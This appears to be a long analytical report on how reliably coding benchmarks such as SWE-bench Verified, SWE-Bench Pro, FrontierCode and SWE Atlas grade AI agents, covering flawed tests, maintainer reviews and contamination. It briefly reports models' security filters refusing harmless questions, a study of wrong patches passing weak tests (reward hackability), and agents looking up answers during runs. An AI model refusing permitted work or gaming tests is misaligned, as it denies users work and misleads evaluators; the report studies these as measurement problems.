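The 2024 review that produced SWE-bench Verified was supposed to remove unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for the best model or a human expert.

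In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 26, they checked for behaviour that was not in the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The task pylint-4551 is an example of the first kind. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show that `a` holds text.

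The contributor who fixed this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but one of the test files imports it:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

If `utils` contains no function called `get_annotation`, Python stops at this line with an ImportError and runs none of the tests in the file. An agent that writes the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, or adds it to an existing function, gets 0. The SWE-bench team had tried to filter out tests that call unguessable names, and three reviewers had looked at the task in 2024, but the task passed both checks.

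In sympy-18199, the tests cover more than the description. The task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that finds whole numbers $x$ satisfying

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. The issue reports that the function misses a solution when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. Its example has $n = 5$, $a = 17 \times 17$ and $p = 17$. Since 289 divided by 17 leaves no remainder, $x = 0$ is a solution, but the function does not return it.

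An agent can fix this by checking whether $a$ is a multiple of $p$ and adding 0 to the list of solutions. But the original pull request also resolved two other issues, and according to its notes, the function now also works when $p$ is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent is given only one. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

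The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with, where unfair tests are most likely. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Unfair tests are probably rarer among those, since o3 passed them consistently and the tests must therefore accept at least one solution that an agent would naturally write. But those tests may also accept wrong solutions, so an audit that starts from failures will miss most false acceptances.

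### Why METR found so few false rejections

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. METR asked maintainers whether they would accept agents' code, and included 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 issues from Verified. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 issues (3.7%).

OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted issues whose tests had actually rejected one. If an agent's patch is wrong anyway, an unfair test doesn't change the grade, so the issue would count as flawed for OpenAI but not for METR.

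The agents in METR's study were also fairly weak by current standards, and weak agents fail many tasks through their own mistakes. As agents improve, false rejections make up a growing share of their failures. If an agent fails 250 of the 500 tasks, the 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed can explain at most a third of those failures. If a better agent fails only 100 tasks, the same 82 could explain most of its failures.

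METR's reviewers also applied a stricter standard by deciding whether they would merge each patch. They accepted only 68% of the original human-written patches when they saw them again. They may have turned down some of the 31 patches that worked but fell short in other ways.

The sample was small and not random. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and the study covered only three of Verified's twelve projects. Even if the sample were random, one case in 27 would give a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 19%. METR used the result to support its assumption that Verified has almost no false rejections, but the evidence is too weak to support that assumption or to cast doubt on OpenAI's 82 tasks.

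### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Five months later it audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews.

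In one review, agents built on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a programmer could work out from nearby code. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task. They first formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference patch, and only then looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and sorted the flaws into four kinds:

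| Flaw | What is wrong | Likely grading error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the description leaves open | False rejection |
| Underspecified description | The tests require behaviour that the description omits and that an agent could not reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests barely check the requested feature | False acceptance |
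| Misleading description | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False rejection |

The first two are new names for the faults in the Pylint and SymPy tasks. The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. A missing test is harder to notice than an unfair one because it doesn't cause any attempts to fail.

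The estimate could be too low or too high. The reviews did not cover the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and some of those must be flawed too. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, so it is unclear how often they would have called an ordinary task broken. Outsiders cannot check the individual decisions because OpenAI published its findings but not its labels for each task (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

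Agents can pass some broken tasks. The best public score had already reached 80.3%, and no agent could have scored much above 70% if every broken task were impossible. Tasks with low-coverage tests are too easy to pass, and on others an agent may guess the required name, remember it from training or find it during the run.

OpenAI blames the way these benchmarks obtain their tasks. People write issues and pull requests to work with each other, often over long discussions, so the description, the code and the tests may not match. SWE-Bench Pro added written requirements to every task to deal with this, but its flaws show that adding text does not ensure a task is described correctly.

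### Wrong patches that pass

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for false acceptances directly. They wrote extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on patches that had already passed the original ones. GPT-5 did most of the writing, in four steps:

1. Read the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and write more tests. Rewrite any that depend on details of the reference patch.
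2. Find the lines of code that affect the change or depend on it, and write tests for those that no test has run yet.
3. Write variants of the reference patch with subtle mistakes that the original tests miss. Have language models vote on whether each variant is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently.
4. Write a new test for every wrong variant that still passes, and loosen any test that fails a correct variant.

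The patches came from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or about one in five. Half of the benchmark's tasks had at least one rejected patch. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

One of the tasks, django-10973, involves the Django command that opens a PostgreSQL database. The issue asked that the command pass the password through an environment variable. Environment variables can hold only text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches skipped the conversion. They passed because the original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, but they would crash if someone entered the password as a number.

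Whether these 25 patches are wrong is debatable. The crash is real, and a careful engineer would want to prevent it. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the new test enforces an unstated requirement. OpenAI objected to the same thing in the SymPy task. Any attempt to strengthen tests using a reference patch runs into this problem, because the patch shows what one programmer did, not what the issue required.

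Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 tasks had tests tied too closely to the reference patch. They corrected these before calculating the one-in-five figure. Leaving out those 53 tasks instead lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15% of the total. The true rate could be lower if the inspection missed other unfair tests, or higher if the new tests still miss some mistakes. UTBoost, an earlier set of extra tests, had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

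They also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the average score fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. Pro's tasks are harder, but its tests are evidently no better. The drop across all of Pro would probably be smaller, because the sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed, and stronger tests can't lower the score on a task that no agent passes.

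Newer models still benefit from weak tests. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote a formal specification for each task in Verified, a mathematical statement of what the new code must do for every possible input. For about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test, they found an input that the patch handled wrongly. These specifications also drew on the reference patch, so they may share some of its incidental choices. But Ma and colleagues accepted each specification only after models had repeatedly tried to show that it was too strict or too loose.

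Another way to measure weak tests is to check whether they accept patches known to be wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write deliberately incorrect patches for 49 tasks from Verified. In 14 of the tasks, at least one of these patches passed. This counts tasks whose tests can accept a wrong patch, so it cannot be compared directly with the share of submitted patches that are wrong. The sample covers only two of the benchmark's twelve projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy, and other projects may have better tests.

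Rajan then checked whether ordinary agents did better on the 14 weak tasks. Across 134 leaderboard submissions, scores were 14 points higher on these tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for the reviewers' difficulty estimates. The published confidence interval of 12 to 16 points was calculated as if the submissions were independent, although they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If pass rates have a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, accounting for the small number of tasks widens the interval to about −5 to 33 points. The weak tasks may also be easier in ways that the difficulty estimates don't capture.

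The same study shows why new tests need checking. A model wrote additional tests for the tasks with the worst problems, and of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference patch. Another model, which only read the tests, had approved many of those 65. Running every new test on known correct code would catch such mistakes, though it would not catch a test that accepts only the reference patch.

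### An audit of both errors

Datacurve, a startup, measured both kinds of error on the same attempts. It drew 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from its own benchmark, DeepSWE, and ran ten model configurations three times on each. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the task. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the results from May 2026 were:

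| Benchmark | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

In one of the false rejections, the original contributor had moved some logic into a helper function. An agent solved the task by keeping the logic where it was needed, but failed because the tests imported the helper.

These figures depend on the model that acted as judge. If it approves a broken patch that the tests rejected, the patch is wrongly counted as a false rejection. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* shows how often this can happen. The company, which sells evaluations of coding agents, had a model score 509 patches for about 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks without running them. Of these, 152 had failed the tests but scored above the average of the patches that passed. Another model reviewed the 152 and classified only 23% as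 valid solutions with a different design, and almost half as near misses that had the right idea but a fault such as a broken import.

Faros AI's judge awarded partial credit, so it was bound to score near misses highly. A judge that has to answer yes or no may do better. Datacurve's results suggest that its judge was not lenient in general, because many attempts failed DeepSWE's tests and the judge's verdicts differed from the test results on very few attempts. But Datacurve both built DeepSWE and ran the audit, so the tests and the judge may be based on the same idea of what counts as correct.

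Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it was promoting a rival benchmark. It published the tasks, the agents' runs and the evaluation software, so others can check the results. VentureBeat says the results need to be independently reproduced before anyone treats them as definitive.

As with the repeated runs on Real-SWE, 900 attempts at 30 tasks are much less informative than attempts at 900 separate tasks would be. In the extreme case where each task's tests grade either every attempt correctly or every attempt wrongly, an error rate of about a third on 30 tasks has a 95% interval from 16% to 49%.

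### What misgrading does to a score

Let $p$ be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves. Let $b$ be the share of its correct solutions that the tests reject and $a$ the share of its incorrect solutions that they accept. Its expected score is then

$$m = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

Suppose an agent correctly solves a fraction $p$ of tasks, and the hidden tests reject a fraction $a$ of correct solutions and accept a fraction $b$ of incorrect ones. The agent's measured pass rate is then $p(1-a) + (1-p)b$, where the first term is the share of tasks with correct solutions that pass and the second is the share with incorrect solutions that pass. If $a$ and $b are the same for two agents, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $1-a-b$.

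VentureBeat writes that the tests "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time" and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Read literally, this means $b = 0.24$ and $a = 0.085$, which gives

$$m = 0.085 + 0.675\,p$$

Two agents that truly solve 70% and 50% of the tasks would score 55.8% and 42.3%, so the 20-point gap between them would shrink to 13.5 points.

The 24% and 8.5% figures are almost certainly shares of all reviewed attempts, because they add up to 32.5% and the same article reports that 32% of them received a wrong verdict. If the tests had instead misgraded 24% of correct solutions and 8.5% of incorrect ones, the overall error rate would lie between those two numbers.

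In that case, the errors are more serious than the literal reading suggests. Suppose that the tests passed half of the attempts. The share of truly correct attempts would be $0.5 + 0.24 - 0.085$, or 65.5%, and the error rates in the formula would be

$$b = \frac{0.24}{0.655} \approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad a = \frac{0.085}{0.345} \approx 0.25$$

The factor $1-a-b$ is now about 0.39, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to about 8. The result is similar for any overall pass rate between 40% and 60%.

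These calculations assume that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every agent, which is unlikely. An agent that submits only empty patches scores 0, but the formula would give it $a$. An incorrect patch has to come fairly close to the right behaviour to pass, and some agents come close more often than others.

False rejections can vary just as much. Suppose two agents both solve 60% of the tasks and have 8.5% of their incorrect solutions accepted. Suppose also that the tests reject 24% of the first agent's correct solutions but only 10% of the second's, because the second tends to pick the same function names as the original contributor. The agents will score 49.0% and 57.4%, even though they solve problems equally well. A model that remembers those names from training would have the same advantage.

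If hidden tests misgraded every agent at the same rate, the errors could narrow the gaps between agents' scores but could not reverse their order, except by chance. Yu and colleagues' results include reversals. Under their stronger tests, the leading agent's score fell by 16.6 points and the runner-up's by 12.0, so the leader went from 1.4 points ahead to 3.2 behind. The original scores were close, so small differences in the error rate were enough to change the order.

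The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro are also too high for the audit's error rates to apply equally to every agent. Even a perfect agent would score only 76% if the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions, and 63% if they rejected 37%. The best public score was 80.3%. Either the strongest agents satisfy strict tests more often than the average agent in Datacurve's sample, or the audit overestimated the number of false rejections. To find out which, engineers could run the disputed patches from a larger random sample and calculate error rates separately for each agent.

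## Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

Hidden tests check only what code does when it runs. Maintainers also have to read the code, fit it into the rest of the project and change it years later, so they may reject a patch that works.

### Passing, correct and mergeable

A patch that passes the hidden tests may still be incorrect, and a correct patch is not always mergeable, meaning good enough for the maintainers to accept without changes. For example, it might duplicate a function the project already has.

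Maintainers also merge code that doesn't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made performance worse, and nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

Some pull requests stay unmerged for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analysed 8,106 fixes from five coding agents. Failing tests and incomplete fixes were frequent problems among the unmerged ones, but so were timing and how the project organised its work.

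Merge rates on GitHub are hard to interpret. According to *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), projects merged 57% of agents' pull requests for performance improvements and 65% of people's. But the median time to merge was about two minutes for agents' merged pull requests and more than two and a half hours for people's. Two minutes is hardly enough time for a review, so in many cases the person who ran the agent probably also merged its code.

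### How METR's maintainers reviewed the patches

METR had maintainers review patches under more controlled conditions. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

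The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. METR used the failed patches to look for false rejections. The maintainers also reviewed 47 randomly chosen original human patches, which the projects had already merged. METR did not reveal who had written each patch, though a maintainer might have recognised an old human patch or guessed from the style.

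METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it was at the time of the issue. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, giving their main reason. They worked on GitHub and followed their usual standards, with two exceptions. The automatic checks that normally run on a pull request were unavailable, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. Nobody had told the agents to write tests, so METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favoured the agents.

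### The 24-point gap

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, or 32 of 47. METR treats this as a measure of how much merge decisions vary and divides every acceptance rate by it:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with an accepted patch}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted acceptance is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

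On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, which divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the five models passed the tests on about 57.6% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 22.7%, or about 33.4% after the adjustment.

METR gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the gap, but this does not include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. This would put the gap anywhere from 16 to 29 points, which is large even at the lower end.

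The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they ought to reject. Let $q$ be the share of test-passing agent patches that are truly mergeable, and let $c$ be the chance that a maintainer accepts an unmergeable one. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the agent patches that had passed the tests, so

$$0.39 \approx 0.68\,q + c\,(1-q)$$

With $c = 0$, about 58% of these patches are mergeable, and with $c = 0.1$ about half are. In either case, METR's summary that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches is reasonable. The adjustment for agents should be larger if maintainers recognised some of the human patches and judged them leniently, because the 68% would then be too high, and smaller if some of the human patches really do fall short of today's standards.

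The gap appeared in all three projects but ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the difference could reflect either the project or that maintainer.

### Why maintainers asked for changes

The maintainers could give three main reasons for requesting changes to a patch: it had poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style the project doesn't use; it broke other code; or it didn't properly fix the reported problem. In the last two cases, the patch was incorrect but passed the tests, so these false acceptances account for part of the 24-point gap.

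The mix of problems changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly fix the problem. Opus 4 produced many more patches that passed the tests but had quality problems only, so its acceptance rate barely rose. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

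METR also found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. Its published figures imply gains of about 28 points a year on the tests and 18 in acceptance. The evidence for this difference in growth is much weaker than the evidence for the gap between test scores and acceptance. The 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 20 points a year. When METR leaves out GPT-5 and keeps only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores. Five models are too few to distinguish steady improvement from a single early jump.

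METR also expressed the gap in working time by estimating how long a task can take a human before a model's chance of success falls to 50%. For Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant that maintainers would accept the code. Few tasks in Verified are very long or very short, so the exact times are uncertain, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

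### From the gap to overstated usefulness

METR presents the gap as a warning against reading benchmark scores as a measure of real-world usefulness. The argument has four steps:

1. **People take a score of 60% to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues.** METR calls this a naive interpretation and does not attribute it to everyone. A reader who uses scores only to compare models is not making this mistake.
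2. **An issue is resolved in practice when the project merges a fix.** This is true of established open-source projects. Someone writing a short-lived program for personal use may need only code that works, and for that person the test score is closer to the right measure.
3. **Maintainers would merge far fewer patches than the tests pass.** The study supports this well for these five models, when each patch is a first and only attempt.
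4. **A patch that maintainers would not merge is worth much less than one they would.** This depends on how much work remains. A patch with a badly named variable is nearly finished, while a patch built on the wrong diagnosis may save no time at all.

The study offers some evidence on the last step, because maintainers also rated how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable, and 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%. When METR counted every test-passing patch with a score of at least 80% as a success, the agents' adjusted results were still only about half their test scores. Many of the agents' passing patches evidently needed more than minor changes. A direct answer would require comparing the time it takes to get an agent's patch merged with the time it takes to write the fix from scratch, and METR suggests a study of this kind.

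METR says it has not found a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the remaining faults, such as ignoring a project's conventions. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

Agents do better when people work with them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that people made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones needed no further changes, so 46% of all the requests were merged exactly as submitted. That figure is not directly comparable with METR's 22.7%, because people chose which tasks to give the agent and could discard its failures before anyone else saw them. The study does show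 that a request for changes often ends in a merge.

No comparable study by maintainers covers newer models. The nearest evidence is from Senior SWE-Bench, where Claude Opus 5.5's score fell by 22.5 points when language models also had to approve the quality of its code.

### FrontierCode: requirements written by maintainers

Human reviews are slow and expensive, and METR's maintainers would have to review a new set of patches for every new model. FrontierCode has maintainers write down their requirements once, so that software can apply them to any number of patches. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which was released in June and has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task.

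Each task has a rubric of separate requirements. Some are blockers, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to merge it. The others concern qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other patch scores the weighted percentage of requirements it meets.

The software checks the requirements in several ways:

- **Hidden tests** check the patch's behaviour. When a task allows many designs, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and wording in the patch.
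- **Project commands** build the program and run its existing tests and style checks.
- **The agent's own tests** run on the original, unrepaired code, where they must fail. A test that passes there cannot detect the fault.
- **Scope limits** restrict which files a patch may change and how large it may be.
- **A language model** reads the patch and judges qualities such as whether it follows the project's conventions.

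To test a rubric, its author tries to get a bad solution past it, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks whether the rubric rejects it. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality and checks that the scores reflect the differences. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but they use this figure for false acceptances in one place and for all grading errors in another. Outsiders cannot check the figure because the tasks are private.

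At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at every level: 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. These are some of the scores on both versions:

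| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The 1.1 scores cover the 100 hardest tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Each model's score is from its best-performing effort setting, which slightly favours models with more settings.

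SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, so the company competes on a benchmark that it also writes and grades. It could have trained the model, even unintentionally, to suit its own rubrics. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) says that the company built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, so comparing the two models provides a rough check. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. If the extra training had suited SWE-2 to the old rubrics in particular, its lead should have shrunk on version 2.0. This comparison does not rule out an advantage that applies to both versions.

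### SWE Atlas: refactoring, writing tests and answering questions

*SWE Atlas*, by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, applies similar grading to work that issue benchmarks mostly leave out. It has 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. In 70 of them the agent refactors code, in 90 it writes tests, and in 124 it answers questions about how a program works. The agent gets credit for a task only if it satisfies every required item in the task's rubric.

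Refactoring shows most clearly what tests miss, because the program should behave the same before and after. In one task, an agent had to replace a two-step procedure in the load-testing tool k6 with a single method and delete the old code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old ones in place. The rubrics check whether the agent has removed the old code and updated every part of the program that used it.

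Every model that Raghavendra and colleagues compared in mini-SWE-agent passed the tests on 60 to 80% of the refactoring tasks. The share of tasks that met all the required rubric items was about 15 to 40 points lower.

For test-writing tasks, the grading software runs the agent's tests twice, once on working code and once with the relevant code replaced by a version that does nothing. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second. In a task from the document manager paperless-ngx, GPT-5.4 tested a case where the correct result was 0 processed messages. The disabled code also returned 0, so the test could not distinguish the two versions.

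The questions require the agent to run the program and observe it. One question is why the first request in a k6 load test shows a connection time and later requests show zero, which happens because the program reuses the connection. A language model checks the agent's answer against a list of required facts.

Scores have risen since the benchmark came out. In refactoring, Claude Fable 5 had reached 54.8% on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard by about June 2026, up from 48.6% for Opus 4.7. In test writing, the best result Raghavendra and colleagues report is GPT-5.4's 44.4%. On the leaderboard for questions, which includes newer models, Claude Opus 5 scored 63.2%, Fable 5.1 scored 60.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1%. Fable 5 scored only 39.0%. Scale Labs counts refusals as failures on this leaderboard, and some models' security filters blocked harmless questions, so a low score does not always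 mean that a model misunderstood the code.

The published margin of error for Fable 5's refactoring score is ±6.8 points, but it was calculated as if the three runs of each task were separate tasks. The true margin of error could be as wide as ±12 points, so the lead over Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance.

### How much is taste?

Maintainers disagree about what good code looks like, and a rubric may reflect one person's preferences. A low score could then mean only that the agent writes in a different style.

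Taste and noise cannot explain all of METR's result. The same maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches and about 39% of the agent patches that had passed the tests. If the patches are treated as independent, the 95% interval for this 29-point difference runs from about 14 to 43 points. Random disagreement would affect both groups equally. A systematic preference for human style could widen the gap, but many of the complaints were about code that didn't work.

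Rubrics are more exposed to this objection because a single requirement can reduce a score to 0. Lu and colleagues give an example from a C++ program called jsonschema. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. For a warning of several lines, one blocker requires the agent to send the whole message through the function:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
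              << "second line\n";
```

Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and printed the rest directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. The maintainer's objection has some merit, because the second version will split the message in two if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file. But a reviewer could point this out in one sentence and the contributor could fix it in a minute. A score of 0 is fair if the question is whether the maintainer would merge the patch unchanged, but it is a poor measure of how much useful work the agent did.

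A rubric, like a hidden test, can be too specific. One SWE Atlas task asks the agent to move the code that deletes a customer's web domain into a separate function. The rubric expects the name `delete_custom_domain` in a particular file, but the request as Scale Labs prints it mentions neither. About 64% of the refactoring tasks avoid this problem by specifying the names to use. Three experts also reviewed every rubric, and Raghavendra and colleagues removed the items that at least two of the three considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

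Language models that apply the rubrics make errors of their own. When every required item must pass, the chance of wrongly failing a solution grows with the number of items, as it does with long lists of hidden tests. A judge that wrongly fails 2% of satisfied items, with errors independent across items, would fail about a quarter of flawless solutions to a task with 15 required items. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend comparing models only under the same version of the same judge, which makes the comparison more consistent but doesn't correct the scores.

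FrontierCode and SWE Atlas lack a counterpart to METR's 68%. Graders could score the patches that projects merged against the rubrics and report how many pass. For FrontierCode, the number might be surprisingly low. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the merged code, and Cognition says its reviews often found cases that the original had overlooked. In one instance, an agent found a security flaw in the merged code. If many of the original patches would fail a blocker, the benchmark's standard is higher than the projects' own, and an agent's score could understate how much of its work would be merged.

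## Contamination: answers learned in training or found during the run

SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro use problems whose solutions are already public. A model may have learned a solution in training, or an agent may find it during the test. Either can raise a score without the agent being better at programming. But most of the evidence shows only that a model had learned an answer or that an agent looked one up, and in many of those cases the agent could have solved the task without it.

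### What a model may know in advance

The task django-11451 concerns Django's login code, which queried the database even when it had no username to look for. The fix adds two lines that make the code stop early. A model could have several advantages on this task:

- **Familiarity with the repository:** it knows where Django keeps its login code. This helps with any Django task, including new ones.
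- **Exposure to the task:** its training data contained the issue or the fix, even if it can't repeat either.
- **Verbatim recall:** it can write out the fix from memory.
- **Answer retrieval:** the agent finds the fix while it works, which requires no memory at all.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried to separate familiarity from exposure. They gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. The table averages their results over the ten models:

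| Source of the issues | Correct file, all issues | Correct file, issues that name no path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other tasks in SWE-bench | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular Python projects | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The models did about equally well on newer issues from SWE-bench's twelve projects and on issues from other popular projects, so familiarity with the twelve projects does not seem to explain their high accuracy on Verified. They were more accurate only on the older tasks in Verified, which suggests that they had seen those tasks in training, although newer issues may also be harder to locate in the code.

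Liang and colleagues also argue that models have memorised SWE-bench Verified more thoroughly than the rest of SWE-bench. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the two shrinks from 3.5 to 1.7 points on issues that name no path or import.

Another test removed the functions that needed changing and asked models to write them again. In Claude Opus 4's answers, 34.9% of the five-token sequences matched the corrected code on Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. When Opus 4 was given only the lines just before a change, it reproduced at least one changed block exactly on 31.6% of Verified's tasks. Some of these matches may be good guesses, because a block can be a single line and this last test had no newer tasks for comparison.

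### OpenAI's probe of three models

In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could recall tasks from SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question them. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, reference patch and tests, then had 15 turns to get details of the task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. It could change its questions, the other model's instructions and the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

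All three models produced text or code from at least some tasks. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the patch for the username task django-11099 when GPT-5 gave it only the task's identifier. The other two published examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests.

Given one phrase from the description of django-11451, GPT-5.2 reproduced the reference patch's new condition word for word. OpenAI calls the output the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition in the wrong place. Some websites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and Django's code looks for that identifier before applying the condition. GPT-5.2's version would stop before looking for it and reject those users' logins.

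In answer to a question from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and a comment from the astronomy library Astropy. The reference patch deletes these lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and any agent attempting the task can read them. The question had also described the behaviour that the fix removed. The answer is good evidence that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but not that it had seen the fix.

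OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give rates in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, and experts checked its answers for details it had not yet been given. Every model tested produced such details for more than 65% of Verified's tasks, and parts of the patch or tests for more than 18%.

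The 65% includes cases where the model only named the right file or function. Liang and colleagues found that models can also do that for about half of newer issues, so the model probably inferred some of these answers. The 18% is better evidence of recall, though a model can also guess a short fix.
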